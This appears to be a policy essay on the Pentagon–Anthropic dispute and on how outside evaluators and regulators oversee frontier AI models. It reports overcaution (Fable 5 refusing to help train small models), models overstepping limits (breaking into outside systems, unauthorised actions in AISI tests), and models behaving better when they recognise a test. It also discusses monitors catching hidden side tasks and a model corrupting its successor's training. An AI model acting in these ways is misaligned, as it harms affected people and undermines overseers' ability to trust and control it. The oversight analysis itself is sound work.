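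The department's greatest power came from its influence over Anthropic's other customers. Its own agreement with the company was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic feared that the restrictions would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about working with a blacklisted company. Anthropic had some of the best AI in the world, but a better model does not protect a company from a government's legal powers.

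The dispute also involved the commitment problem. The department said Anthropic might secretly change a future model to reflect its own moral views, whatever the contract allowed. Anthropic could promise not to, but officials said they did not trust it. The company doubted that current law did enough to limit AI surveillance, so a promise of "lawful" use did not reassure it.

The district court found little basis for the department's fear. Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and the department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The military's existing copies of Claude therefore gave it some protection in a dispute, because Anthropic could not take them back.

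Replacing those copies still took the government and its contractors considerable effort, even though they had won the right to walk away. According to the Reuters reporters Jeans and Stone, Palantir had used Claude to build parts of Maven, a military platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, and had to undo that work. MeriTalk reports that Michael said in June the department had completed about two-thirds of its transition.

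Meanwhile, a new model improved Anthropic's position. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, White House officials met the company to discuss working together, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model. TechSpot reported after the August ruling that other federal agencies still used Anthropic's products. The government could manage without Claude for many purposes, but parts of it did not want to give up the best available tool for finding software flaws.

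The courts have so far reached different conclusions. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the label, ruling that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Her ruling did not require the department to buy Claude. But Hegseth had also labelled the company under a second law, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation 2–1. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted that a restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

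According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

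Neither side has got what it wanted. Anthropic kept its two restrictions but remains shut out of military contracts, while the department is replacing a model that Hegseth had credited with "exquisite capabilities". The department could walk away because it had working copies of Claude to use during the transition and rival American labs that wanted its business. A foreign ministry that reaches Claude only over the internet has no such copies, and if Washington restricted all American labs at once, the ministry couldn't switch to another American lab either.

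## What unequal capability does to oversight

A regulator has to supervise the companies in its field however far it falls behind them, whereas a party to a negotiation can walk away from a much stronger counterpart. The bodies that now check frontier AI include government institutes, the European Union's AI Office and private evaluators such as METR. They depend on AI companies for the models they examine, and often for their best tools.

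### What an overseer needs

An overseer needs to know which models exist, test them, understand the results and act in time. Knowing which models exist is hard when a company uses its best ones internally. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), staff were already using the stronger one, Model 2, heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Anthropic publishes such disclosures only every three to six months, so an internal model could stay unknown to outsiders for most of a model generation.

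In *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, Kim (2026) contrasts AI with the early internet, which grew out of a US Defense Department project. Public bodies set the internet's research agenda and protocols, so officials could see where it was going. Private firms produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, and governments don't have the same inside view of them.

Models become harder to test as they improve. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities, and could not find one. A completed task sets only a lower bound on a model's ability. To find the upper limit, an evaluator needs tasks that the model fails, and these become harder to write as models overtake the people who write them. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based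 that judgment partly on information from Anthropic.

An overseer with full information may still not understand the results. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what the evidence showed overall.

External reviews also lag behind new models. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July. METR published its two reviews of the report on 20 October and 5 November, 97 and 113 days after that cutoff, or about two release cycles at the leading labs' current pace. By the second review, Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5.1 and METR had tested an early version of Mythos 5.2.

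### The case of the Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators have previously fallen behind the companies they supervise. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees approve much of their own work on its behalf, because it lacks the staff and specialist knowledge to do it all itself. At Boeing, about 40 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 employees with this authority.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail's stabiliser each time it acted, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and key FAA officials did not know. Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012, but Boeing did not give the FAA that result. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and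 March 2019, that killed 346 people.

The FAA was also slow to act on what it did know. After the first crash, it estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the problem. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

AI evaluators likewise depend on the company for most of what they know, but in other ways their position is worse. FAA engineers could have understood MCAS if Boeing had told them about it, whereas nobody fully understands a frontier model. The FAA could also ground the aircraft, and Boeing needed FAA certification to deliver it, but an AI company generally needs no certificate to use a new model internally.

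Unlike an aircraft under inspection, an AI model can also sometimes recognise that it is being tested, and may behave better during the test. When the British institute AISI replayed a scenario in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. This makes it hard to tell how much their behaviour had improved.

### Who can test the strongest models

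Outside evaluators used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release. METR's check of Mythos 5.1 in September was typical. METR had ten business days of access through an API, the interface that lets software call a model, and could read the model's reasoning (METR, 2026). Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview one employee. METR received no payment, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

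Evaluators also need a version of the model with its safeguards removed, because a refusal hides what the model can do. Whether they get one depends on the company and the evaluator. METR has said that OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 without the usual safeguards to test before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said in mid-2026 that it had no access to a version of Claude Fable 5 without the strict filters that block some AI research work.

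The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, sets a more general standard. Signatories agree to give evaluation teams adequate access to the models that pose the greatest risks, including, "as appropriate", to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code also calls for qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already found safe or the company can't find anyone suitable. But companies keep considerable discretion, because they can weigh wider access against the security of their models.

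The Code is voluntary, although signing it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on such models since August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself, through an API or with the source code. These legal powers go far beyond what METR can do, but the office needs staff who can use them, and public bodies tend to adopt AI slowly.

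AISI and its American counterpart have tested models by agreement with the developers. AISI, for example, tested Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off. A government institute can use such tests to learn what a model can do, but not how its developer uses it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. For instance, a model might try to corrupt the training of its successor. The danger then depends on the company's monitoring and its response to warning signs, and an outsider can't test either through an API.

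AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study of AI agents used within Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access similar to that of its own staff. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move in at Anthropic") (2026) reports that the company can't veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

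OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The best-documented outside check of 2026 shows how much an evaluator can learn from a company's own account. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. The report argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment would probably not have escaped the company's tests, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if it had.

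Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

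The public version of the risk report left out some examples that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much and could not have discovered the mistake.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because safeguards or alignment training would prevent one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

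That last doubt greatly reduces the value of their agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that a reviewer calls a low risk low 95% of the time. If the reviewer mistakes a high risk for a low one only 10% of the time, a verdict of "low" reduces the chance of high risk from 10% to 1.2%. If the reviewer makes that mistake 60% of the time, the same verdict reduces it only to 6.6%. A favourable review is weak evidence if the reviewer would probably have given one even if the risk were high.

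The reason for the verdict, that models have limited capabilities, will also weaken with each generation. METR's tests in June had already failed to find the upper limit of Mythos 5's capabilities.

METR had much more information for its review of the section on automated research. Anthropic's threshold for an early warning was progress at twice the rate before AI began to speed it up. The company said it had not reached that threshold but was less sure of this than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

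METR has accepted the bottom line in each of these cases while doubting the evidence or leaving an important question open:

| METR's check in 2026 | What METR had | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| May, automated research, February report | The report and some confidential material | Risk very low, but the report's evidence inadequate |
| June, Mythos 5 before release | API access and a little company information | Progress roughly on trend, but no upper limit found |
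| October, misalignment, August report | The internal report only | Risk probably low, mainly because capability was limited |
| November, automated research, August report | The internal report and extensive confidential data | Risk low, but warning threshold plausibly crossed |

METR's November review, for which it had the most access, came closest to contradicting Anthropic. One case can't show that access was the reason, since the October review addressed a different question. But it suggests that an evaluator who sees only the company's own account may miss disagreements they would find by examining the underlying data.

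### Studying a model and using it

Studying a model requires different access from using it. To study a model, an evaluator may want to remove its safeguards, read its reasoning, inspect its internal workings, or retrain it to see whether hidden abilities appear. To use a model in its own work, the evaluator needs roughly what an employee of the lab has, including the newest version, a high usage limit, and permission to give the model confidential documents. An institute could be allowed to attack a model in a sealed test environment but still have only an ordinary office chatbot for writing its reports.

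Anthropic's search for past incidents shows why overseers need to use AI as well as study it. Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during hacking tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two searches for such cases. The first covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The second covered roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per transcript, a person would need about 4,000 working years to read all 481 million.

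An overseer that wanted to repeat this search would need a strong model, the transcripts and the compute to process them. Safeguards meant for ordinary customers could also hinder its work. Some outside safety researchers reported that Fable 5 refused to help train even small experimental models, although others did similar work without trouble.

Using an AI company's own model to check the company creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but a misaligned Claude might not be honest about its own risks. An overseer could use a rival's model instead, but that would send one company's secrets to another's servers. The safest choice may be to run an open-weight model on the overseer's own computers, though as of December 2026 such models are about three months behind the frontier.

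### The case for equal access

Some safety researchers want trusted outsiders to have the same models as the labs' own staff. They argue mainly that if AI research sped up, insiders could do several times as much work as outsiders using a model only three months older, when outside checks mattered most. Vetted outsiders would also add little risk if they were few. If there were one for every five employees with access, and each was as likely as an employee to leak secrets, expected leaks would rise by a fifth.

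Outside scrutiny can also improve a company's own checks, even before it begins. Anthropic's first search for incidents missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Its staff noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR, which had not yet examined anything.

The risk of leaks is a good reason to control how outsiders get access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names compute and training information as commercially sensitive, and says other details could help malicious actors. The company can reduce the risk by having evaluators work in its offices on its machines, as METR's six employees do. This works better for a few evaluators than for dozens of research groups, and it gives the company control of the equipment its overseers use.

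Accidents are a serious objection to outside testing, because evaluators deliberately run models in dangerous conditions. AISI left internet access on when it tested Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. An outside partner also built the tests behind Anthropic's four incidents, in which a setup error connected Claude to the internet. These cases support strict standards for isolating tests, and AISI has since stopped routinely allowing internet access. But they don't show that labs should do all the testing themselves, since Anthropic failed to notice the connection in its own tests.

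The hardest objection to answer is that evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers and METR can only publish what it finds.

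As Gyges points out, METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything. It can still tell the public when the company's evidence is weak, and it has done so repeatedly. This is useful, but a company could end the arrangement after one damaging finding, and evaluators who know this may soften their criticism without meaning to. Giving evaluators a legal right of access would remove much of this pressure, especially if a common fund paid for their work.

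Money for evaluation is no longer scarce. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It also says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in their trusting the technology.

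In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that auditing is the right model at this stage. An accountant checks a company's books against agreed rules, but AI companies don't make standard claims about safety, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public so that many experts can argue about it and develop standards. This would also reduce dependence on a few chosen evaluators. Publishing the evidence conflicts with Anthropic's wish to keep it from competitors, and the redactions to METR's November assessment show that the conflict affects the most useful evidence.

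### Checking with weaker tools

An overseer doesn't always need tools as good as the company's, because checking work is often easier than doing it. A simple program can verify every step of a mathematical proof that only a frontier model could find. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey's sample was too small and its questions too vague. Anyone with the survey data and some training in statistics could have found these faults.

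Overseers can also require companies to provide evidence that is easy to check. Kim points to genetically modified crops, where governments decided how to assess the risks and who had to demonstrate safety before a crop entered the food supply, without trying to match the industry's research. This approach works when the regulator knows what a convincing demonstration looks like. Nobody yet knows what that would be for a claim such as "this model has no dangerous hidden abilities".

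A weaker checker is least reliable when what it checks might be hiding something. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model did a software task while another looked for signs that it was secretly pursuing a second task. The monitor's accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. METR also measured how much it helped the monitor to read the other model's reasoning. This access can partly make up for a weaker monitor if the reasoning is honest.

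Rare events cause trouble even when nobody hides them. If each of Anthropic's four incidents appeared in one transcript, an overseer reading at random would have to read about 250 million of the 481 million to have a 95% chance of finding even one. It would have to screen all of them by machine, and a less accurate screening model would leave more work for people. Suppose the overseer's model reviewed the 9.2 million filtered transcripts and somebody then spent ten minutes on each one it flagged:

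| Harmless transcripts wrongly flagged | Transcripts for people to read | Working time for one person |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92,000 | almost 8 years |
| 0.1% | 9,200 | 9 months |
| 0.01% | 920 | 4 weeks |

A government institute could handle the last two rows and perhaps, with enough staff, the first. Extra staff can make up for a weaker model that raises too many false alarms by checking its alerts, but they can't make up for one that fails to recognise the incidents, because nobody will read the transcripts it doesn't flag.

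An overseer may even have reason to choose a weaker model. Researchers who study how to control untrustworthy AI often use an older, better understood model to monitor a newer one, because the older model is less able to deceive them or secretly cooperate with the newer one. An overseer could do the same and reserve its access to the newest model for harder questions, such as whether a company's argument has a hidden flaw.

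### Rules on disclosing internal models

Evaluators can't check a model they don't know exists, so disclosure has to come first. California's SB 53 is one of the few laws that deal directly with developers' internal use of their own models. It requires large frontier developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use every three months, unless they propose another reasonable schedule. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, so officials learn more than the public does.

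The EU's rules depend mainly on whether a company sells its model in Europe. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a training-compute threshold, and must give the AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time the model goes on the market. A company may be exempt from both duties if it never sells the model and uses it only for its own research. The voluntary American review also doesn't cover a model that no partner will receive.

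For the rest, outsiders rely on company policy. Anthropic's reports cover some unreleased models and describe a review before internal use. But *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the recent criticism that a weaker compliance framework, which the company created to supplement its main safety policy, has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz also writes that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden much of state AI law.

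Companies have one good reason to resist publishing everything, since even the news that a capability exists can help rivals reproduce it. A confidential notice to a regulator would avoid most of this problem. It could give the dates when a model finished training and went into internal use, its scores on agreed tests, and the kinds of work the model does. A company would need little time to prepare the notice, and the regulator would know which models to ask about.

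A company would have to give notice when it starts using a model internally, not on a fixed schedule. At the current pace, three months is less than half a model generation, so a quarterly summary is only slightly out of date. If AI made research ten times as fast, a company could go through four generations between summaries.
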